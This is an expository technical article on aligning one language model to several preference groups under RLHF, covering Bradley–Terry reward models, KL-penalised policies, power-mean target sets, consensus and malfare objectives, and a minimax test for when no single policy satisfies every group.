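# Consensus across preference groups in RLHF, and when no policy satisfies every group

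## Background: one model, several objectives, several groups

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to those picks so that it can give any answer a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This usually produces one language model for everybody, although its users weigh its qualities differently. Some care mostly about helpfulness, and others care mostly about avoiding harm. A designer may therefore want a single model that gives each group enough of what it cares about, but sometimes no such model exists.

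### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method into deep learning with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language by asking people to pick the best of four pieces of text. In their early trials, people had struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

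*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a typical comparison from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises checking. The user prefers the second answer.

The usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone picking $y$ over $y'$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

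$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be picked. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable.

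The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons don't determine the zero point. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices. This is harmless when the only question is which response scores highest, but it matters when a group demands an average reward of at least, say, 0.6, because that threshold is meaningless until the zero point is fixed. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025), which formulated the consensus problem for groups with different priorities, fixes the zero point by convention, requiring the average reward on each objective under a known baseline model to equal a known constant.

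### The penalty for moving away

A policy is a model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, written $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. Training a policy for expected reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate and the policy can drift towards responses that exploit its errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for its distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before RLHF began:

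$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses $1/\beta$ where most other papers use $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in its formulas means a weak penalty.

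For a given reward and a positive $\beta$, the best policy has a closed form. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A small $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response, while a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. The KL penalty can also help define the task. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the raters judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

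### Objectives and groups

So far there is one reward. An objective is a quality on which responses are scored, and each objective has its own reward function. The standard pair is helpfulness and harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gathered separate comparisons for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on the mixture learned both reasonably well, and larger models handled the combination better. Some of the apparent opposition between the objectives was therefore a matter of distinguishing prompts that call for help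 from prompts that call for refusal.

Better reward models do nothing, however, about people who agree on how helpful and how harmful a response is and disagree about which matters more. A group, in the sense that Xiong and Singh use, is a set of people who share one way of weighing the objectives. Group $n$ has a weight vector $\alpha^{(n)}$, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one number for each objective. In the simplest case it values a response at the weighted sum

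$$r^{(n)}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i^{(n)}\, r_i(x,y).$$

They also allow other ways of combining the scores, including using only the lowest one. The functions $r_i$ are the same for every group. Xiong and Singh call the reward on each objective its "inherent value" and the weights the subjective part.

Groups of raters can differ in how they score a response on each quality, as well as in how much weight they give each quality. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on five qualities. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and participants aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than younger ones did. The study probably shows more disagreement than ordinary use would, because the prompts all concerned gender and the responses came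 from a model without safety filtering.

The formalism can handle this by treating "toxicity as men judge it" and "toxicity as women judge it" as two objectives, with each group putting zero weight on the other's. The groups then share the same reward functions again, but there are more objectives and fewer comparisons for each. A demographic category is also a poor stand-in for a group that shares one weight vector. Within the categories that Ali and colleagues used for training, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

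### A small example

Suppose someone locked out of a house asks a model how to open the door without a key. Of three possible responses, A gives full instructions, B declines, and C explains how door locks work and suggests a locksmith. The rewards in this example are invented for illustration, and the calculations that use them don't come from a published source.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Value to group 1, weights (0.8, 0.2) | Value to group 2, weights (0.2, 0.8) |
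|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group 1 values A at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the other entries are calculated the same way. Group 1 ranks A first, then C, then B, and Group 2 ranks them in reverse. Both groups agree on every number in the two middle columns. Unless stated otherwise, $\beta$ is zero, so a policy is a choice of three probabilities, with no penalty for departing from a reference model.

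### What one policy can deliver

To compare policies without committing to anybody's weights, keep the objectives apart. The expected reward vector $S(\pi)$ has one entry per objective:

$$S_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_i(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The same penalty is subtracted from every entry. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), a later paper on training for several preferences at once, uses the same convention. Because a group's weights sum to one, the weighted sum of the entries is the group's expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. This is the ordinary RLHF goal with that group's own reward.

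In the example, the policy that always gives A has the vector (1, 0). One that tosses a fair coin between A and C has (0.8, 0.3), halfway between the vectors for A and C. More generally, when $\beta$ is zero, choosing policy $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and policy $\pi'$ otherwise gives the vector $\lambda S(\pi) + (1-\lambda)S(\pi')$. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), on an agent that acts for several principals, explicitly assumes that the agent can randomise in this way at the outset. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that in reinforcement learning with several objectives, when policies can randomise, the achievable vectors form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For the three responses, it is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6).

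When $\beta$ is positive, a mixture of two policies need not land on the straight line between their objective values. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third and $\beta$ is 0.1. Always giving A incurs a KL penalty of 0.1 × log 3, about 0.11, and yields (0.89, −0.11); always giving B yields (−0.11, 0.89). The midpoint of those two vectors is (0.39, 0.39). An even mixture of A and B is closer to the reference model, so its penalty is only about 0.04 and it yields (0.46, 0.46). Because the KL divergence is a convex function of the policy, a mixture does at least as well on every objective as the corresponding point on the line.

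This is why we define the attainable set as all reward vectors that some policy equals or exceeds on every objective. This set is convex for any $\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 0$, it is the triangle and everything below or to the left of it, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical.

Most of the vectors in that set are dominated by others. For language-model training, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines one policy as Pareto-dominating another if it does at least as well on all objectives and strictly better on at least one. For example, C dominates an even mixture of A and B, which has the vector (0.5, 0.5). The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable vectors that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. Here it has two straight segments, from A to C and from C to B. Between A and C, giving up 0.1 of helpfulness gains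 0.15 of harmlessness. Between C and B, giving up the same amount gains only about 0.07.

Convexity also means that any policy on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, as *Servant of Many Masters* shows for two principals. The converse can fail when a weight is zero, because a policy can then maximise the weighted sum while doing worse than it could on the objective with zero weight. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$ and C always scores 0.6. So A scores highest when $w$ is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C in between. Both groups in the example have weights outside that middle range, so neither would choose C for itself.

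### What a pooled reward hides

Standard RLHF does not use weight vectors. It pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward to them. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share the same latent preference mechanism. According to Halpern and colleagues, it also treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth, and the trained reward fixes a trade-off between values while obscuring how that trade-off was made.

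In the example, the conflict between the groups can disappear completely when their comparisons are pooled. If equal numbers of people from each group compare the responses, each choosing by the Bradley–Terry formula on their own group's values, group 1 picks C over A about 45% of the time and group 2 does so about 60% of the time. The pooled rate is 52.44%. For C against B, the two groups' percentages are swapped, and the pooled choices between A and B split evenly. The reward model that fits these data gives A and B the same score and C a score about 0.098 higher.

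If everyone instead weighed the two objectives equally, they would value A, B and C at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and would pick C over A 52.50% of the time, compared with 52.44% for the split population. Telling these rates apart would take around three million comparisons, and Bai and colleagues collected about 160,000 in all. An evenly split population and one in full agreement therefore produce practically the same reward model, and training on it leads to C. Recording who made each pick would quickly distinguish the two populations, because group 1 picks A over B 65% of the time and group 2 only 35%.

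Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes the annotator's identity and also the objective in use, as when a developer merges helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into one dataset. Their illustration is a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather see something other than details of the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, and the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooled training ranks responses by an old voting rule, the Borda count.)

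Raw disagreement rates cannot show how much people's preferences differ, because noise alone can lower agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. But Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, even though they understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, says that nobody can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once". If alignment means that every group gets its favourite, an example with three responses is enough to show this, since group 1's favourite is A and group 2's is B. But people often accept less than their favourite. Response C gives each group 0.6, while a model of its own would give it 0.8. Whether C satisfies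 both groups depends on the minimum each will accept.

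## The consensus objective: target sets and the distance to their intersection

To check whether C is acceptable to both groups, a designer has to specify what each group accepts. Xiong and Singh define the region of reward vectors that a group accepts with three settings: the group's weights, an exponent that controls how far a good score on one objective can make up for a bad score on another, and a threshold. The designer then looks for the policy whose expected reward vector is closest to the region that all the groups accept.

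### Combining the objectives into one score

Write $z$ for a reward vector and $\alpha$ for a group's weights. The group's aggregated reward is the weighted power mean

$$M_p(z;\alpha) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the weighted average from the lock example, so helpfulness can make up for any lack of harmlessness at a fixed rate. As $p$ falls, low entries lower the score more. At $p = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the score is defined as the limit, the weighted geometric mean $\prod_i z_i^{\alpha_i}$. At $p = -\infty$ the score is the lowest entry.

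Take the policy that tosses a coin between A (full instructions) and C (an explanation and a locksmith), with the vector (0.8, 0.3):

| Exponent $p$ | Type of mean | Group 1, weights (0.8, 0.2) | Group 2, weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weighted average | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0 | weighted geometric mean | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| −1 | weighted harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| −∞ | lowest entry | 0.30 | 0.30 |

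In the last row the weights drop out, so the two groups score every policy identically. Both prefer C, because A and B each score zero on at least one objective. Intermediate values of the exponent also matter. With $p = 1$, group 1's favourite policy is always to give A. With $p = 0$, that policy scores zero for group 1, and its favourite is the coin toss in the table, which scores 0.66 against 0.60 for C. According to Xiong and Singh, nearly all earlier work on RLHF with several objectives used only the linear case.

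An objective with zero weight can cause a problem at $p = -\infty$, because the lowest entry might be one the group doesn't care about, such as "toxicity as women judge it" for a group of men. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, rules this out by requiring every weight to be positive. In practice the designer would leave the irrelevant objective out of that group's formula.

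Cousins also gives the main argument for using this family of formulas, proving that only power means meet a short list of requirements for condensing several people's welfare into one number. Among these requirements, raising someone's welfare should raise the result, people whose welfare stays the same shouldn't affect a comparison, doubling everyone's welfare should double the result, and if everyone has a welfare of 1, the result should be 1. Adding the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that the more even of two distributions with the same average must count as at least as good, limits $p$ to 1 or less.

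Cousins's entries are the welfare of different people, whereas Xiong and Singh's are one group's scores on different objectives, where the case for evenness is weaker. Some people might prefer an assistant that is excellent at one thing to one that is middling at two, even when the weighted averages are equal. Representing that preference would require a $p$ above 1, which the framework excludes.

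### Target sets

Group $n$ has its own weights $\alpha^{(n)}$, exponent $p^{(n)}$ and threshold $c^{(n)}$. Its target set contains every reward vector that meets the threshold:

$$W^{(n)} = \big\{\, z : M_{p^{(n)}}\big(z;\alpha^{(n)}\big) \ge c^{(n)} \,\big\}.$$

With two objectives and $p = 1$, the target set is the region on or above a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. With $p = -\infty$, it is the quadrant above and to the right of the point $(c, c)$. Exponents in between give regions with a curved edge. Lowering $p$ while keeping $c$ fixed shrinks the set, because the power mean never rises as $p$ falls. Two groups with the same weights and threshold can therefore have different requirements if their exponents differ.

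All these sets are convex. Cousins shows that the power mean is concave for $p \le 1$, so the score of a blend of two vectors is at least the same blend of their scores. If both vectors meet the threshold, every point on the line segment between them does too. The intersection of several target sets is therefore also convex, so each policy's vector has exactly one nearest point in it.

The KL penalty can change whether a policy satisfies a group, because $S(\pi)$, the vector that must lie in the target set, includes the penalty. Suppose that in the earlier case with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, both groups use $p = 1$ with a threshold of 0.5. A policy that always gives C scores 0.6 for each group before the penalty of 0.11 and 0.49 after it, so it satisfies neither group. The reference model has no penalty, so it scores 0.533 and satisfies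 both. The penalty can also make an entry of $S(\pi)$ negative, in which case the power mean is generally undefined unless $p$ is 1 or −∞.

For a single group, Xiong and Singh suggest setting $c$ to the highest aggregated reward any policy can reach. Minimising the distance to the target set is then the same as maximising the group's reward, so ordinary RLHF is a special case. With several groups, that choice of $c$ would require one policy to maximise every group's reward, which is impossible in the lock example.

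In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, an overview of their group's work, Shapira, Xiong and Singh report that a designer can learn the weights by observing which objective people choose to give feedback on. They also study how much data on past decisions is needed to learn an aggregation rule from the power-mean family. Thresholds are harder to learn this way, because picking C over B shows which one someone prefers but not whether either is good enough.

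### The distance to the intersection

A vector satisfies every group if it lies in the intersection of all $N$ target sets. The consensus objective is to find the policy whose vector is closest to that intersection:

$$\min_\pi \; d\Big(S(\pi),\; \bigcap_{n=1}^{N} W^{(n)}\Big),$$

where $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance. If some policy's vector lies inside the intersection, the minimum is zero.

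If $\beta = 0$ and $p = 1$ again, and both groups demand 0.7, the intersection is a wedge with its tip at (0.7, 0.7). The closest policy always gives C. Its vector (0.6, 0.6) is 0.1 short on each objective, so its distance from the intersection is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.141$.

Each group's own target set is slightly closer to C than that, at a distance of 0.121. The closest point to C in group 1's set is about (0.72, 0.63), where group 2 would score only 0.65. The consensus objective measures the policy's distance to the nearest point that satisfies both groups, so reaching group 1's set alone doesn't minimize it.

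The alternative that Xiong and Singh offer does measure each group's distance separately. They call it malfare minimisation, using Cousins's word for the opposite of welfare:

$$\min_\pi \; \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \zeta_n \, d\big(S(\pi), W^{(n)}\big)^{2q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1.$$

The weight $\zeta_n$ sets how much group $n$ counts. With $q = 1$, the objective is a weighted sum of squared distances. As $q$ grows, the largest distance counts for more, and in the limit only the group furthest from its target matters. The exponent is at least 1 because distances are harms, and for harms Cousins's version of the evenness requirement excludes exponents below 1.

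Suppose both groups count equally and both still demand 0.7. Always giving A satisfies group 1 but leaves group 2 at a squared distance of 0.368, so the malfare is 0.184 at $q = 1$ and approaches 0.368 as $q$ grows. Always giving C gives a malfare of 0.015 at every $q$.

The formulas measure distance between reward vectors, which can differ from a group's shortfall in its own score. With $p = 1$, the distance equals the shortfall divided by the length of the group's weight vector. If a group cares about only one objective, its weight vector has length 1, so a shortfall of 0.1 is a distance of 0.1. If a group splits its weight evenly between two objectives, the length is 0.71, and the same shortfall is a distance of 0.141. The malfare objective therefore penalises a given shortfall more heavily when the group's priorities are balanced, which may be unintended.

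If every $\zeta_n$ is positive, both objectives are zero for exactly the policies that satisfy every group. Their minimizers can differ only when no such policy exists.

### Demands that are compatible on paper

The intersection is never empty when weights are non-negative and sum to one. If every entry of a vector equals $t$, its power mean is $t$, whatever the weights and the exponent. A vector with every entry equal to the highest threshold that any group sets therefore satisfies every group. For example, if group 1 demands 0.5 and group 2 demands 0.9, then (0.9, 0.9) satisfies both.

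The groups' demands therefore never contradict one another in this framework. Consensus fails when the responses available to the model, together with the KL penalty, leave no policy that produces a vector in the intersection. A better response could make consensus possible. If the model found a fourth way to answer the lock question that scored 0.9 on both objectives, the same two groups with the same weights would both be satisfied at any threshold up to 0.9. Checking whether the current policies reach the intersection requires a separate test.

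A single user can also request scores that no policy can reach. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, discuss SteerLM, an earlier method in which users ask for specific scores. Someone who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* could request a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A helpful summary that short may be impossible, and they warn that the model's output can then become uncontrolled. The consensus objective handles this case better because it still identifies the policy nearest to the requested scores.

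### When one group wants less of what another wants

The guarantee depends on everyone wanting, or at least accepting, more of every objective. This is plausible for harmlessness but not for length or informality. For this reason, Wang and colleagues give users signed weights. A user with weights (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity wants helpful, short answers, while one with (0.8, 0.6) wants helpful, long ones.

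Opposite signs also appear in feedback data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets. For each, they trained a small network to describe the difference between two responses with a few readable features, then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of winning with length held constant. Informal language raised the win rate by 7 percentage points among Reddit users, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. In Bai and colleagues' data from Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points.

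Because the datasets also differ in their prompts and candidate responses, these figures don't isolate differences between people. A joke that suits a Reddit thread, for example, may be out of place in a conversation about religion. Still, people probably differ in the tone they want.

With signed weights, the power mean may be undefined because a negative weight can put a negative number under the root. Suppose, then, that $p = 1$. Let one group demand a verbosity of at least 0.5 and another a verbosity of at most 0.3. No vector satisfies both, so the intersection of their target sets is empty, the distance to it is undefined, and the consensus objective can't rank policies. The malfare objective still works because each target set is nonempty.

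The intersection can still be non-empty when groups' weights on an attribute have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues' two users disagree about verbosity but both want helpfulness, so a reward vector with enough helpfulness satisfies both. If each has a threshold of 0.7, a helpfulness of 0.875 and a verbosity of 0 are enough. For groups with $p = 1$, the intersection is non-empty at any thresholds if some change in the reward vector would benefit every group. If no such change exists, high enough thresholds make it empty.

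A designer can also remove the negative weights by adding brevity as a separate objective, scored as one minus verbosity. The second group then demands a brevity of at least 0.7. All the weights are now non-negative, and the vector (0.5, 0.7) satisfies both groups, but no response can achieve it because verbosity and brevity always add up to one. The distance is well defined again, and the nearest policy has a verbosity of 0.4, which misses each group's threshold by 0.1. The people and the responses haven't changed, so whether a conflict shows up as an empty intersection or an unreachable one depends partly on how the designer sets up the objectives.

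### Once every group is satisfied

Suppose both groups in the lock example demand 0.5, with $\beta = 0$. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often has the vector (0.533, 0.533) and is worth 0.533 to each group. Always giving C is worth 0.6 to each. Both policies lie inside the intersection, at distance zero, so the consensus objective treats them as equally good, although both groups would be better off with C. The policy a developer ends up with depends on the training algorithm and its starting point.

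The objective also does not depend on how any surplus is divided between the groups. If both thresholds are lowered to 0.4, the coin toss between A and C passes with 0.70 for group 1 and 0.40 for group 2. Always giving C passes with 0.60 for each group, and the coin toss between B and C passes with 0.40 for group 1 and 0.70 for group 2.

Goal programming, which operations researchers have used since the 1950s to get as close as possible to a set of targets, has the same known weakness. It can return a solution that could be improved on one goal without worsening the others. Raising the thresholds until they are only just reachable helps. If both thresholds are 0.6, always giving C is the only policy that passes. A second rule can also choose among the policies that satisfy everyone, for example by maximising the groups' total reward.

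### Satisfied on average

The entries of $S(\pi)$ are averages over prompts as well as responses, so a group's low scores on one topic can be offset by high scores on another. Suppose half of all prompts are about locks and half are about medicines, and that both topics offer responses with the same scores as A, B and C. A policy that gives full instructions on locks and refuses every question about medicines has an average vector of (0.5, 0.5), so with $p = 1$ and thresholds of 0.5 both groups count as satisfied. Yet group 2 gets 0.2 on every question about locks, and group 1 gets 0.2 on every question about medicines. A member of group 1 who asks only about medicines doesn't benefit from the group's higher scores on locks.

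When $p$ is below 1, it also matters whether the averaging comes before or after the power mean. In their introduction, Xiong and Singh apply the power mean to the scores of each response, but the target sets apply it to the averages. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "scalarised expected returns" when the averaging comes first and "expected scalarised returns" when it comes last. The two orders give the same result for a weighted average but can give very different results for the lowest entry. The policy that gives full instructions on locks and refuses on medicines averages 0.5 on each objective, so its lowest average is 0.5. But every response it gives scores zero on one objective, so the average of the lowest scores is 0. Under the target sets, a group that cares only about each answer's lowest score would count as satisfied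 at a threshold of 0.5 without ever receiving an answer it found acceptable.

The power mean is concave for $p \le 1$, so averaging before taking it gives a score at least as high as averaging afterward. Target sets are therefore the more lenient standard.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) suggest when each order is appropriate. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and delay, so averaging first makes sense. A patient who goes through a treatment once cares about how it turns out that time. A developer with millions of conversations resembles the company, while a user with one urgent question is closer to the patient. Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need both standards, such as keeping a worker's exposure to a toxic substance safe both each day and over many months.

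In Xiong and Singh's framework, a designer can protect groups topic by topic by treating helpfulness on medical questions and helpfulness on questions about locks as separate objectives. A low exponent then stops a group's gains on one topic from making up for its losses on another. As with splitting toxicity by gender, this leaves fewer comparisons for each objective.

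## When one policy can satisfy every group

With three responses and two groups, the limits are easy to see. Always giving C, the explanation with a locksmith, is worth 0.6 to both groups, and no policy is worth more than 0.6 to both. A developer with thousands of prompts and dozens of groups can't find the limits by looking at a table. For groups that use weighted averages ($p = 1$), there is a test that determines whether some policy satisfies every group and, if none does, gives a short proof that none exists.

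### Averaging the demands

Suppose a policy $\pi$ satisfies every group, so $\alpha^{(n)} \cdot S(\pi) \ge c^{(n)}$ for each $n$. Take any mixture of the groups, meaning non-negative numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ that sum to one, and average the $N$ inequalities with those numbers:

$$\bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot S(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar c(\lambda), \qquad \bar\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n \alpha^{(n)}, \quad \bar c(\lambda) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n c^{(n)}.$$

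The left side is the score that $\pi$ would get from an imaginary group with the averaged weights. That score can't exceed what the imaginary group would get from its own favourite policy, which is

$$V(\lambda) = \max_\pi \; \bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot S(\pi).$$

If a common policy exists, then $V(\lambda) \ge \bar c(\lambda)$ for every mixture $\lambda$. If the inequality fails for even one $\lambda$, no policy satisfies all the groups. That $\lambda$ is a certificate of failure, which anyone can check by solving one ordinary RLHF problem with the averaged weights as the reward.

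In the lock example with $\beta = 0$, suppose both groups demand 0.7. Mixing them equally gives an imaginary group with weights (0.5, 0.5), which values A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.6. Its best score is 0.6, below the averaged threshold of 0.7, so no policy over these responses can meet both demands.

The equal mixture doesn't catch every failure. If group 1 demands 0.65 and group 2 demands 0.55, the averaged threshold is 0.6 and the equal mixture passes. But if group 1 makes up two thirds of the mixture, the averaged weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the averaged threshold rises to 0.617. The best score is still 0.6, so no policy meets both demands.

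### Why passing is enough

If every mixture passes, a common policy exists. A game in which a designer picks a policy and a critic picks the mixture shows why. The designer's payoff is $\bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot S(\pi) - \bar c(\lambda)$, the margin by which the policy clears the averaged threshold. A critic who knows the policy does best by putting all the weight on the group with the smallest margin, so the designer can guarantee a payoff of at least zero only with a policy that satisfies every group.

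The test reverses the order of play. The critic commits to a mixture, and the designer answers with the best policy for it. Moving second usually helps, but here the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and Maurice Sion later extended, rules out any advantage:

$$\max_\pi \min_\lambda \big[\bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot S(\pi) - \bar c(\lambda)\big] \;=\; \min_\lambda \max_\pi \big[\bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot S(\pi) - \bar c(\lambda)\big] \;=\; \min_\lambda \big[V(\lambda) - \bar c(\lambda)\big].$$

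The theorem applies because the payoff is linear in $\lambda$ and, since the KL divergence is convex, concave in the policy's response probabilities. Both players also choose from closed, bounded, convex sets (given a finite list of responses). A common policy therefore exists if and only if

$$\min_\lambda \big[V(\lambda) - \bar c(\lambda)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) uses the same game for a broader class of problems, in which an agent's average measurements must lie in a convex target set.

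The minimum also shows how much every threshold could rise together before the demands became unreachable or, if it is negative, how much they would all have to fall to become reachable. For demands of 0.65 and 0.55, the minimum is about −0.017, so lowering both by about 0.017 makes them just reachable, by a policy that gives A one time in six and C otherwise.

When every group has the same threshold $c$, the averaged threshold is $c$ for every mixture. The highest common threshold is then

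$$c^* = \min_\lambda V(\lambda).$$

In the example, $V(\lambda)$ is 0.6 when group 1 has between one third and two thirds of the weight, and higher otherwise. So $c^* = 0.6$, and C attains it.

The target sets that Xiong and Singh define also exclude vectors with negative entries. Requiring entry $i$ to be nonnegative is equivalent to adding a group that puts all its weight on objective $i$ and has a threshold of zero. The designer can add one such group per objective and run the same test. In the example with $\beta = 0$, this changes nothing because no reward is negative.

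### Running the test before training

With a positive $\beta$, the designer doesn't have to train a model to find $V(\lambda)$. Write $R = \bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot r(x,y)$ for the imaginary group's reward. The group's best policy is again $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Under that policy, $R - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response, so the score is the average of that quantity over prompts:

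$$V(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\big(\bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big].$$

This function is convex in $\lambda$, and so is $V(\lambda) - \bar c(\lambda)$. The test is therefore a convex problem in $N$ numbers, one per group, and standard methods won't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The language model's billions of parameters are not variables in this problem.

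Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives A, B and C equal probability. The two groups mirror each other, so the minimum falls at the equal mixture:

$$c^* = 0.1 \times \log\frac{e^{5} + e^{5} + e^{6}}{3} \approx 0.545.$$

The policy that attains it gives C about 58% of the time and A and B about 21% each. It scores 0.558 on each objective, minus a penalty of 0.012 for its distance from the reference model. The result, 0.546, is higher than the 0.49 from always giving C.

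In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of formula for training under safety constraints. They estimate it from responses a model has already written, scored by reward models. One of their illustrations uses 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A developer could run the feasibility test on similar data and reuse the scores whenever a group changes its threshold.

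The estimate of $V(\lambda)$ tends to be too low, though. A response that the reference model gives once in ten thousand tries will rarely appear among 128 samples, but it can account for most of the true average inside the logarithm if its reward is very high and $\beta$ is small. Even without rare responses, the logarithm of a sample average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. A test on samples can therefore report a deadlock that doesn't exist.

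Errors in the reward models can affect both the certificate at 0.7 and the finding that 0.6 is reachable. If each objective's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every response, $V(\lambda)$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, because the weights sum to one. The certificate has a margin of 0.1, so it holds under any reward error smaller than that, but the finding that 0.6 is reachable has no margin, so even a small error could overturn it.

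### Curved target sets

The same reasoning extends to groups with $p$ below 1, whose target sets have curved edges. Let $W$ be the intersection of all the target sets. If no attainable vector lies in $W$, a straight line (a plane or its equivalent with more objectives) separates the attainable set from $W$, because both are convex. Every group accepts more of any objective, so the line's direction has no negative entries, and rescaling makes them sum to one. A common policy therefore exists exactly when

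$$\max_\pi \; d\cdot S(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{z\in W} \; d\cdot z \qquad \text{for every weight vector } d.$$

For every weighting $d$ of the objectives, the best policy must score at least as high as the lowest-scoring vector that all the groups accept. A $d$ that fails this condition is again a certificate that no policy satisfies every group. In this version, $d$ has $m$ entries, one per objective instead of one per group, but checking each $d$ requires finding the lowest-scoring vector in $W$.

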